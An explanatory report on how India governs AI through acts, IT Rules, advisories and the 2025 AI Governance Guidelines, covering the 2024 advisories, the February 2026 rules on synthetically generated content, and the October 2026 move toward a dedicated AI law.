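# India's October 2026 move toward a dedicated artificial intelligence law

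## Acts, rules and guidelines in Indian technology law

In October 2026 the Indian government said it wanted a law on artificial intelligence (AI). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, said the government was preparing a dedicated AI law. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised to publish a consultation paper, which would ask for the public's views, within a month, but by 6 December the government had still not published it, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

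Before October 2026, India governed AI through voluntary guidelines and laws that Parliament had passed for other purposes. How much an AI law would change depends on what each kind of legal instrument can do. Acts of Parliament and the rules that ministries make under them are legally binding, but advisories and guidelines are not binding by themselves.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Example |
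|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Anyone to whom the act applies, up to the whole public | Whatever the act lays down, such as prosecution or a fine | Information Technology Act, 2000 |
| Rules | A ministry, using a power in an act | Only people and firms within reach of the parent act | Only the consequences that the parent act provides | The 2021 rules for online platforms |
| Advisory | A ministry or a regulator | Nobody by itself | Nothing by itself, though existing law still applies | The IT ministry's AI advisory of March 2024 |
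| Guidelines | A ministry, often on a committee's draft | Nobody | Nothing | India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 |

### Acts and the rules made under them

An act can cover a use of AI without mentioning AI. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) give the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or voices. The Information Technology Act (the IT Act) and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, already apply to someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person.

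Parliament rarely settles every detail in an act, and it leaves some for a ministry to fill in by making rules. PRS Legislative Research's *Regarding IT Rules* explains that this is because a ministry can change a rule quickly, whereas only Parliament can amend an act, which can take a long time. Lawyers call such rules subordinate legislation. Regulators that have powers under their own act can also make subordinate legislation.

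Rules have the force of law, but only within the limits of the parent act. Section 87 of the IT Act lets the central government make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act" by publishing them in the Official Gazette (LawX, *Section 87 of The Information Technology Act, 2000*). A rule that created a new crime, or gave firms duties outside the act's scope, would exceed that power, and a court could strike it down.

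Within those limits a ministry can move fast. The government issued an amendment on AI-made content on 10 February 2026 that took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). After making a rule, the government must lay it before both Houses for thirty days of sitting, and Parliament can then modify or repeal it, according to the copy of the act on LawGist. PRS Legislative Research's *Parliament to examine rules notified by the government* describes the committees that examine rules as under-resourced and calls actions to amend or annul a rule "quite rare".

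### Advisories and guidelines

In an advisory, a ministry or regulator tells firms how it reads the law or what it would like them to do. The IT ministry issued one on AI on 1 March 2024 and replaced it two weeks later. Among other things, the revised text asked platforms to label AI output that might be unreliable. *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), by the law firm AZB & Partners, sorts Indian measures into those in force, in draft or advisory, and lists this one as advisory. Ignoring the labelling request in 2024 had no legal consequences in itself.

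In practice, the distinction between advisories and binding rules is not always clear. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, says platforms are "mandated" under such advisories to prevent bias, which overstates their legal force. The ministry's draft rules of 30 March 2026, revised on 21 April, would make compliance with its written advisories one of the duties of online platforms, provided that each advisory states its legal basis and the class of platforms it covers. As of 1 July, AZB & Partners still listed these rules as a draft.

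Guidelines are weaker than acts and rules. The AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas. Under them, firms should comply with existing law and also adopt voluntary frameworks, publish transparency reports and give users a way to complain. A firm that skips the voluntary measures faces no penalty. Pavan Duggal, an Indian technology lawyer who wants a dedicated AI law, told the German broadcaster DW that his first objection was that the guidelines lack the force of law and nothing happens to those who disregard them. The drafting committee chose voluntary measures to avoid burdening a young industry. It also expected that some might later become mandatory and be enforced by each sector's regulators, which would require a rule or an act.

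The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 are binding law for online platforms, despite the word "Guidelines" in their title. They are usually called the "IT Rules".

### The IT Act and safe harbour

The IT Act is India's main law on computers and online services. It gives legal recognition to electronic records and signatures and defines several computer crimes. Its most important category for AI policy is the *intermediary*, which means anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to that record. Intermediaries include telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes.

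The act also covers social networks, although *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) points out that it does not mention social media. Social networks count as intermediaries because they store and pass on what their users post. India has therefore already extended an old definition to a new industry once, and it has tried to do the same with AI.

Section 79 of the act gives intermediaries their *safe harbour*, a protection from liability for other people's content. Parliament added the protection in its present form in 2008, and the ministry wrote the first rules on its conditions in 2011, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The text, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* gives in full, works in three steps:

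- An intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available.
- This holds only if the intermediary is passive and careful. Either it merely provides access to a communication system, or it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the content. In both cases it must also observe "due diligence" and follow whatever guidelines the central government prescribes.
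- The protection falls away if the intermediary helped to commit the unlawful act. It also falls away if the intermediary knows of unlawful material, or has a government notice about it, and fails to remove it quickly.

The wording on due diligence and prescribed guidelines gives the ministry power over platforms. The ministry can add a duty to the IT Rules without going back to Parliament, and a platform that neglects the duty risks losing its safe harbour.

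Suppose a user posts a fake video that defames a doctor. The doctor can sue the user, but the platform is not liable as long as it has its safe harbour. If the platform has neglected its duties under the IT Rules, it loses that protection and the doctor can sue it too. A large platform carries far more content than it could vet, so liability for all of it is a serious threat.

CMS calls the ministry's enforcement indirect, which is accurate in general. For most breaches of due diligence, the platform loses a defence rather than paying a fine, and the loss matters only if somebody brings a case and the content breaks some other law. An exception is failure to preserve required information, which Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a government summary of duties and penalties, lists as an offence punishable by up to three years in prison.

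The threat of losing safe harbour also works only on companies that need that protection because they host other people's content. It has no effect on how a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and little effect on a company that trains a model and sells it to hospitals.

The IT Act is harder to apply to chatbots and image generators. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* say it is unclear how the definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate data in response to a user's prompt, or autonomously. They also say that section 79 would probably not protect many systems that generate or modify content, since the protection depends on leaving the content alone. If that is right, the makers of such systems are more exposed than a social network, because they may be liable for unlawful output from the start. The ministry would also have less influence over them, because it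 could not threaten to withdraw the protection. The guidelines call for Parliament to amend the IT Act to state how the law classifies AI systems, what their makers and users must do, and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### The DPDP Act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act) is India's privacy law. Parliament passed it in August 2023, and it takes effect in stages until May 2027. Under the act, "data fiduciaries", roughly the organisations that decide why and how to process someone's personal data, must obtain informed consent, keep the data secure and report breaches. The most significant ones must also carry out impact assessments and audit their algorithms. A dedicated Data Protection Board enforces the act and can impose monetary penalties directly, as Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains.

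The DPDP Act matters for AI because developers train models on large amounts of text and images, much of it about real people. The act covers the use of personal data for training without consent, though the Guidelines committee listed several open questions, such as how far the act exempts personal data that is already public. Because the act covers only personal data, it may not apply to a model that helps someone break into a power grid, even if the harm is great.

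### Who does what

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. It administers the IT Act, makes the IT Rules, and would draft an AI law. Vaishnaw is its political head, and the secretary, S. Krishnan, is its senior civil servant. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that when reporters asked Krishnan in July 2026 when a law might come, he said officials can prepare draft legislation but that he could not comment on when it would come out.

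The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), Sood, advises the government on science and does not draft MeitY's bills, but it has been closely involved in AI policy throughout. A subcommittee under the office wrote the January 2025 report on which the Guidelines build. News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reports that Sood unveiled the Guidelines that November, with Krishnan present. The PSA's statement that a law is on its way is therefore well-informed evidence of what the government intends, but it does not commit MeitY, which has to write the bill.

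No single body regulates AI. Each regulator deals with it inside its own field, and some of them can issue binding instruments as well as advice:

- The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, supervises banks and other lenders. A committee it set up published a report on AI in finance in August 2025, with 26 recommendations. The report is guidance, but MeitY's committee took its seven principles from there.
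- The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the securities market under an act of 1992. In February 2025 it amended its regulations to make the exchanges, brokers and other firms it supervises responsible for the AI they use, including tools they buy from others. AZB & Partners lists these amendments as in force.
- The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) handles cybersecurity incidents. Under the IT Act it is an offence to disobey its directions, with up to a year in prison, a fine or both, according to Nyaykosh. Its blueprint of May 2026 on defending against AI-assisted attacks, by contrast, is only advice.

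### What only an act can do

Suppose the government wanted developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to test them for dangerous abilities before release and report serious accidents, or face a fine. It could ask for this in guidelines at once, but developers could decline. A duty in the IT Rules would bind only intermediaries, and the sanction would be the loss of a safe harbour that a developer may not have. SEBI could require such tests of stockbrokers, the RBI could require them of banks, and the Data Protection Board could act where personal data was at stake. None of these regulators could impose these duties on a developer simply because it had built a powerful model.

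Only an act can create a new offence or kind of penalty, set up a regulator with its own powers, or place duties on firms that no existing act covers. Parliament can do this by passing a new AI law or by amending an older act, which the Guidelines committee preferred. For example, Indian law forbids doctors to reveal the sex of a foetus, in order to prevent sex-selective abortion. The committee wanted that act reviewed because AI models that read medical scans could be misused to reveal it.

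The choice of instrument also determines who makes the decision. The ministry can draft a rule, publish it and bring it into force on its own authority, and Parliament seldom intervenes afterwards. An act needs a vote in Parliament, so it takes longer to pass and its mistakes are harder to correct. It was therefore reasonable to begin with guidelines for a technology that changes every few months.

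## Guidelines instead of a law, 2018 to January 2026

From its first national AI strategy in 2018 until January 2026, the Indian government planned to govern AI mainly through existing laws and voluntary measures. It twice considered stricter measures. In May 2023 it talked of a regulatory framework for AI platforms, and in March 2024 it asked platforms to get its permission before releasing untested models, a demand it dropped two weeks later. The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 gave the fullest explanation of why India did not yet need an AI law, but predicted that Parliament would pass new laws later.

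### The 2018 strategy and the 2023 answer to Parliament

In the budget speech for 2018–19, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, the job of setting up a national AI programme. *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the discussion paper NITI Aayog published in June 2018, is mostly about spreading the use of AI in healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport. One short chapter deals with ethics, privacy and security.

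NITI Aayog wanted a privacy law, which a committee under Justice Srikrishna was already working on, but it did not propose an act on AI. It favoured separate frameworks for particular sectors, as Germany had done for self-driving cars, and it encouraged developers to assess the privacy risks of their own systems. It also suggested four limits on what companies would owe when AI caused harm:

- A victim would have to show that the company had been negligent. Under the alternative, strict liability, it would be enough to show that the product caused the harm.
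- A company that had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve its product would have a safe harbour, which would remove or limit its liability.
- Each company involved would pay only for its own share of the damage. Under joint and several liability, by contrast, a victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them.
- Nobody could sue over speculative damage or the fear of future damage.

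These proposals were generous to developers. In the same chapter, NITI Aayog described most AI systems as black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and results but barely understand how they work. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system would therefore have to prove that it was made carelessly, even though experts themselves find such systems hard to explain.

On 5 April 2023 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, in a written reply that the government was "not considering bringing a law" or regulating the growth of AI. He was answering Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of Parliament who had asked what the government intended to do. Shortly before Yadav's question, Sridhar Vembu, the head of the Indian software company Zoho, had written to the government asking for immediate regulation, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. Deccan Herald's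 *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* reports that Vaishnaw acknowledged the risks of bias, privacy violations and unclear responsibility for harm. He proposed to address them by standardising responsible AI and promoting best practices.

The government softened this position within six weeks. On 16 May it said it was considering a regulatory framework for platforms such as ChatGPT, covering issues including algorithmic bias and copyright, according to the Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023). It said it would draft any law with like-minded countries, but no such law followed.

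### The advisories of March 2024

Concern about deepfakes led to MeitY's next attempt at stricter control. On 26 December 2023 it sent platforms an advisory telling them to follow the existing IT Rules when dealing with deepfakes. On 1 March 2024 it sent a second advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), which opened with a complaint that platforms were neglecting their duties under those rules.

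The second advisory covered much more than deepfakes. MeitY asked platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, as The Hitavada's *'Seek nod before launching AI models in India'* (2024) reported. It also asked for a pop-up warning users that the output might be wrong, and told platforms to ensure their systems did not permit bias or discrimination. Every large language model sometimes gives false answers, so on a literal reading the permission requirement covered all of them.

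Start-up founders objected, including Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, and start-ups argued that the requirement could damage AI innovation in India. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a rushed foray into regulation. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* records concerns about the scope and legality of the advisories, and The Wire reported doubts about the legal basis for the requirement.

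On 4 March, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, tried to calm critics by writing on social media that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups were exempt. It was still unclear who was covered, because some start-ups have very many users and neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define "start-up" or "significant and large platforms" (AZB & Partners, 2024). Chandrasekhar also called permission and labelling an "insurance policy" for platforms, since consumers could otherwise sue them. However, an advisory cannot change who is liable in court, so a platform with permission could still have lost such a case.

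On 15 March MeitY replaced its first advisory with a revised one that dropped the permission requirement, according to Dhameliya (2024) in *Advisory by MeitY on Artificial Intelligence Deployment*. MeitY reportedly sent the revised version to eight large platforms, which Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight* lists as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not among them.

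Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. But the same agility let MeitY ask for government approval of AI models without a vote in Parliament or a settled definition of which models it meant, and companies had to guess whether they needed permission. The committee that later wrote the Guidelines advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary.

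### The report of January 2025

By the end of 2024 the government had stopped ruling out a law, but it had not announced one. In the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, Rajeev Shukla asked whether it was planning to regulate AI by law and, if not, why. In his reply of 6 December, printed in MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw did not say whether it was. He cited the IT Rules, the threat of losing safe harbour and the DPDP Act. He also mentioned an advisory group under the PSA that was to address "India-specific regulatory AI framework" questions.

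The government had set up that group in 2023, and the group formed a subcommittee on AI governance. The subcommittee's members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras; Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog; and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. The subcommittee's report came out on 6 January 2025, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025). MeitY asked the public for comments and received more than 2,500.

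In one response, the law school of India's Dhirubhai Ambani University and the Swiss consultancy RegHorizon (2025) objected that the subcommittee had adopted standards from the Global North and overlooked the more pressing needs of poorer countries. They wanted principles designed for India.

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee to review the comments and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it, and Ghosh and Sharma were members again. The committee borrowed principles of Indian origin from the RBI's committee and adapted them for use in every sector. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) describes the result as a significantly revised version of the January report.

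In their terms of reference, the government asked the two committees for a framework that would promote innovation while reducing risk, a rationale based on local conditions, and practical advice for companies and regulators. It did not ask for draft legislation, which helps explain why neither committee produced a bill.

### The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025

MeitY published the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Some press reports date them to 2026, possibly because a government background paper of 15 February 2026, also called *India AI Governance Guidelines*, describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". The summit took place in New Delhi that month.

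The committee began with seven principles, which it called *sutras*:

- **Trust is the foundation.** People will not adopt AI on a large scale unless they trust the technology, the organisations that build it and those that supervise it.
- **People first.** Humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over restraint.** Governance should encourage people to adopt AI and develop new uses for it.
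- **Fairness and equity.** Developers should test their systems for discrimination, including against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability.** Responsibility should depend on what a company does, how much harm its system could cause and what care the law expects of it.
- **Understandable by design.** Users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, as far as this is technically feasible.
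- **Safety, resilience and sustainability.** Systems should detect anomalies and give early warnings, and developers should prefer smaller models that use fewer resources.

"Innovation over restraint" attracted the most attention, but the committee said responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint only "all other things being equal". Read literally, this applies when the considerations are otherwise balanced, so a clear danger would still justify a restriction. It matters most when the evidence is uncertain, because whoever wants the restriction must then prove it is needed. In line with this, the committee advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" and to threats to life, livelihood or well-being.

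The recommendations cover six areas. Two of them, infrastructure and capacity building, aim to promote AI rather than control it. The government was already offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, at subsidised prices. The committee wanted to add tax rebates for small firms that buy certified AI products, and training for officials and police.

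The committee called for a review of existing laws and for common standards, such as for identifying AI-generated images. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies could test new technology under supervision and with some legal immunity, provided they published what they tested and the risks they observed.

Under risk mitigation, the committee sorted the dangers of AI into malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to national security. It found that India needed data on how often such harms occur, so it proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report their own failures in confidence and without the threat of penalties. NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy had similarly suggested investigating AI failures the way airlines investigate crashes.

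The committee favoured a graded system of liability, in which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk and the care it had taken. It also noted the RBI committee's suggestion that regulators tolerate first-time or one-off errors, but insisted that the rule of law was paramount.

The last area was institutions, where the committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the PSA, to coordinate ministries and regulators and look for gaps in the law. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The recently created AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards, and existing regulators would remain responsible for enforcement. In April 2026, the government set up its inter-ministerial body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), with Vaishnaw as chair instead of the PSA.

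#### Voluntary measures and the action plan

The committee relied on voluntary measures to cover much of what existing law did not require. These included industry codes, technical standards, audits and public commitments. Two examples were a playbook for developers by Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, and a telecom standard for measuring whether an AI system is fair.

Since nobody can enforce such measures in court, the committee looked for other ways to get companies to follow them. It suggested rewarding companies with government endorsements, technical help, access to sandboxes and venture capital. It also expected pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings. Some of this depends on outsiders knowing what a company has done, but the committee allowed companies to send transparency reports containing sensitive or proprietary information privately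 to regulators.

The committee also said MeitY might publish a schedule for complying with these measures within nine to twelve months. Counted from publication, that period would end between August and November 2026.

The action plan put the work in order:

| Stage | Institutions and evidence | Law and standards |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Set up the AI Governance Group and its expert committee; prepare the incident database; develop a way of classifying risks in India | Look for gaps in existing law and suggest amendments; clarify liability; adopt voluntary frameworks |
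| Medium term | Run the incident database; test sandboxes in high-risk fields | Publish common standards; amend laws where necessary |
| Long term | Review the framework continuously; study possible future risks | Adopt new laws for emerging risks and capabilities |

The plan therefore included new legislation from the beginning, although as the last stage. The committee did not say how long each stage should take.

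### Why the committee thought existing law was enough

The committee's case against an immediate AI law appears in several parts of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. India's main goal at this stage is to use AI for growth and inclusive development. It should therefore regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone.
2. Existing laws already cover many of the harms that AI can cause.
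3. Regulators such as the RBI already supervise their own sectors and can enforce the law there.
4. Where an existing law has a gap, a targeted amendment can fill it.
5. India needs more evidence of the harm that AI causes there. Incident reports and voluntary measures can supply it and show which binding rules would be useful.
6. AI is changing quickly, and burdensome rules could hold back a young industry.

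The committee concluded that "at this stage" India did not need a separate law, "given the current assessment of risks".

To support the claim about existing laws, the committee listed seven harms and the acts that apply to each. For example, an AI-made sexual video of a child falls under the IT Act, the criminal code and a child protection act, and the Consumer Protection Act covers misleading advertisements for AI services. The argument is strong where AI is a new way of doing something already illegal, but weaker on hiring discrimination. There, the committee cited a wage law and acts protecting disabled people, transgender people and members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have historically faced severe discrimination. These laws might not protect an applicant rejected by a hiring tool because of their age.

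The list does not cover loss of control over an AI system, although the committee had named it as a category of risk. The committee recommended human oversight, regular testing and audit trails in critical sectors, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to intervene, as in high-speed trading.

The argument about evidence also works better for some risks than for others. If a lending model treats one group of borrowers unfairly, a regulator can study the early cases and write a better rule. But if a model could help attackers shut down a power grid, waiting for documented cases in India could mean waiting for a disaster. Companies may also not report failures voluntarily if they fear victims will sue.

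Even if all six premises are true, they do not rule out a narrow AI law. Parliament could, for example, pass a short act that only required companies to report serious incidents, which would supply the evidence the committee wanted without regulating the technology in detail. The argument is mainly against a broad law with many compliance duties, and against passing it early.

#### The gaps and the conditions for new law

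Besides the unclear position of AI systems under the IT Act, the committee acknowledged several other gaps, including one in copyright law. Indian law allows limited "fair dealing" with protected works for private, non-commercial use, including research, but the committee thought this exception might not cover many types of AI training. It suggested considering an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works), combined with protection for copyright holders. It left the details to a separate committee that the commerce ministry's industry department had set up in April 2025.

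The committee asked whether AI development was compatible with purpose limitation, the data protection principle that an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for. Developers of general-purpose models often cannot say in advance what people will use the models for. The committee called deepfakes "a growing menace to society", wanted immediate action on them and allowed for additional legal measures. It also warned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, might force India to rethink its approach.

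The committee foresaw binding rules in three situations. If existing regulations could not deal with an emerging risk, the government might introduce new rights or obligations. As the industry matured, regulators might make some voluntary measures compulsory. In the long term, India would adopt new laws as risks and AI capabilities changed.

The committee did not say what model ability, or what number or kind of incidents, would meet these conditions and justify a law. Because the case against a law depended on "the current assessment of risks", the government could change its position by changing its assessment, without rejecting the Guidelines.

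### Criticism and the government's reply

At the launch, MeitY secretary Krishnan said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau. Sood summed up the framework as "Do No Harm".

The critics doubted that existing laws were enough to regulate AI. Duggal complained to DW that companies could disregard the Guidelines without consequences. Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) called the Guidelines a pragmatic step but noted that the DPDP Act was not yet in operation and the planned Digital India Act was still pending. Mint expected the results to show whether India needed a dedicated AI bill.

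Mint's point about timing was serious. The committee used the DPDP Act as a leading example of an existing law that covered AI, but also wrote that the act would come into force only after the government had issued the rules to implement it. In November 2025, people could not yet use the act against the misuse of personal data, even though Parliament had passed it.

Krishnan answered the demand for legislation by leaving the possibility open. If the need arose, he said, the government "will not be found wanting", according to a news report on Singit's website. This was consistent with the action plan, but it did not answer Duggal's objection. A promise to legislate later gives a company no reason to follow voluntary measures now, unless the company expects the law to be stricter for those that ignored them.

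The government repeated its position in the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, said a new "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that applies across all sectors, was not required "at this stage". The government's Press Information Bureau published the answer as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

That heading overstates what the Guidelines can do, because a non-binding document cannot forbid a company to release a high-risk system. According to the same answer, the Guidelines created no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies and relied on the IT Act, the DPDP Act and the rules of each sector. Any prohibition would have to come from one of those. Prasada's answer is still important as a record of official policy, because it shows that ten months before the October 2026 statements, the government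 was telling Parliament that existing law was sufficient.

### The techno-legal approach

Prasada also told the Rajya Sabha that India combined legal safeguards with technological solutions instead of relying only on laws or market forces. The government was funding research at the IITs and other institutions on tools that detect deepfakes, protect privacy and improve cybersecurity. Officials call this combination the techno-legal approach, which means building legal requirements into the design of AI systems so that technology helps enforce them.

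The PSA's office set out the approach in a white paper on 23 January 2026, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. The office argued that governance has to operate inside AI systems through technical controls, and that existing laws should supply the legal basis. It did not propose a standalone AI law, as Bansal's *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law* (2026) explains. Sood described the aim as embedding "legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design", according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*.

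The white paper applies these controls at five stages in the life of an AI system, starting with data collection. AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"* lists the main elements, including standard automated checks, audit trails that let others see what a system did, and the use of public digital infrastructure to keep compliance costs low.

The clearest example comes from the Guidelines and concerns the consent that the DPDP Act requires. Normally a company promises to obtain it, and a regulator steps in afterwards if the company breaks the promise. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system that began in the financial sector, checks for permission before any data move. In simplified form, it works like this:

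1. A lender asks to see a customer's bank records.
2. If the customer agrees, the system records the permission as a digital consent token.
3. The bank's system checks the token and sends the records that it covers.
4. If there is no valid token, the bank's system does not send anything.

If the lender ignores the rule, it cannot get the records through this system, and an auditor can later check which permission allowed each transfer. The committee considered a similar design for AI training, in which developers would receive personal data only with permission and in a form that protects privacy.

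It also listed the drawbacks. Techniques that protect privacy can make a model perform worse on some tests, and controls on training data have little effect on what a model does after training. A developer could have consent for every record and still produce a model that discriminates or helps criminals. The committee therefore also wanted bias audits, transparency frameworks and rules for sensitive sectors.

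Consent suits this kind of enforcement because a computer can check whether a consent token exists. Many other legal duties require judgement. A program cannot easily decide whether a hospital took reasonable care in choosing a diagnostic model, or whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Someone first has to define the duty and decide how to measure compliance.

The techno-legal approach therefore depends on law more than the contrast with "relying only on laws" suggests. The committee recommended it for cases with a clear regulatory objective, such as data protection or non-discrimination. It can reduce the cost of complying with existing legal duties and make them harder to evade, but it does not create new ones.

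## How far existing law reached AI in 2026

While the government was telling Parliament that existing law was sufficient, MeitY was adding to it. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before it published the AI Governance Guidelines, the ministry released draft rules on AI-generated images, audio and video. The final rules, issued on 10 February 2026, are binding because they amend the IT Rules. Financial regulators and courts also applied binding law to AI. Most of this law applies to companies that host content or use AI in their business, and little of it to the companies that build the models.

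### The February 2026 rules on AI-made content

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) introduced the term *synthetically generated information* (SGI). Content is SGI if it meets three conditions:

- It consists of sound, pictures or video.
- Someone has used a computer to create or alter it artificially or algorithmically.
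- It seems authentic, and it shows a person or event so convincingly that people are likely to take it for a real one.

The definition covers a cloned voice of a film star or a lifelike video of a flood that never happened, but not an obvious cartoon or any written text.

MeitY excluded three kinds of ordinary work. The first is good-faith editing, such as correcting colours or reducing noise, that does not materially change the meaning. The second is preparing documents, slides, teaching materials and research outputs, including hypothetical examples, as long as the result is not a false document. The third is using software only to translate something or make it clearer, more accessible or easier to search, without changing any material part of the original. Subtitles clearly fall under the third exclusion. Dubbing a speech into Tamil in a clone of the speaker's voice is harder to classify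 because it translates the speech but also generates new audio.

The main duties apply to any intermediary whose service lets users create or share SGI, which includes social networks. The intermediary must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or spreading SGI that breaks any law. MeitY named four kinds in particular:

- sexual or obscene content and content that invades someone's privacy, including child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
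- false documents and false electronic records
- content about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- false depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive.

Users may share other synthetically generated information (SGI), but it must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. As far as technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent metadata or a similar record of its origin, with a unique identifier for the service that made it. The intermediary must not let users remove the label or the metadata. Someone can still film the screen with a phone, and the new recording will not contain the original metadata.

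Social networks above a threshold of five million registered users in India, which the IT Rules call "significant social media intermediaries", have further duties. Before publishing a user's content, they must ask the user whether it is synthetically generated information (SGI), check the answer with suitable technical tools, and label the content if either the user or the tools identify it as SGI. The measures they take must be reasonable and proportionate, so one missed fake is not automatically a breach. A network that knowingly permits or promotes SGI that breaks the rules, or knowingly fails to act on it, counts as having failed in its due diligence.

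#### Shorter deadlines

MeitY also shortened the time that platforms have to respond to orders and complaints. These limits apply to all unlawful content, whether or not anyone used AI to make it. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* sets out the new ones:

| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
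|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A request to remove certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Officials need written authorisation to send notices, and police officers who send them must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. The three-hour limit applies to notices under section 79 of the IT Act. The government can also issue blocking orders on specified grounds under section 69A, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). The article describes the Sahyog portal, set up by a cybercrime centre under the Home Ministry, as a contentious part of the system.

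In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, Nanda (2026), a law student, argued that such short limits presuppose that platforms monitor content before anyone complains. This is less convincing for official orders and individual complaints, which identify particular content. To meet those deadlines, a platform mainly needs staff on duty at all hours. But the separate duty to prevent unlawful SGI does require screening, and Nanda pointed out that automated tools handle satire and Indian languages badly. Platforms also have a reason to remove too much, because they may lose their safe harbour if they leave up an unlawful fake but lose very little if they remove a lawful parody.

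Nanda also objected to the low threshold for a prohibited depiction. It only has to be false and likely to deceive, whereas courts in celebrity deepfake cases usually look for some harm. A clear label might keep a realistic parody from deceiving anyone, but MeitY made no exception for labelled depictions.

He also worried about privacy. The rules let a platform disclose to the victim the identity of a user who made unlawful synthetically generated information, without a judge's approval. A false accuser could use this procedure to unmask a critic. MeitY added that disclosure must accord with applicable law, but how much this protects users depends on how platforms and courts interpret those words.

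#### The threat behind the duties

A platform that neglects these duties risks losing its safe harbour. But section 79 protects only passive platforms, and the new rules require platforms to screen what users post. MeitY tried to resolve this conflict by declaring that removing content in compliance with the rules does not break the conditions of section 79. Nanda doubted that a rule could give protection that the act itself might not. If a court agreed with him, platforms could lose their safe harbour either for screening content or for failing to screen it.

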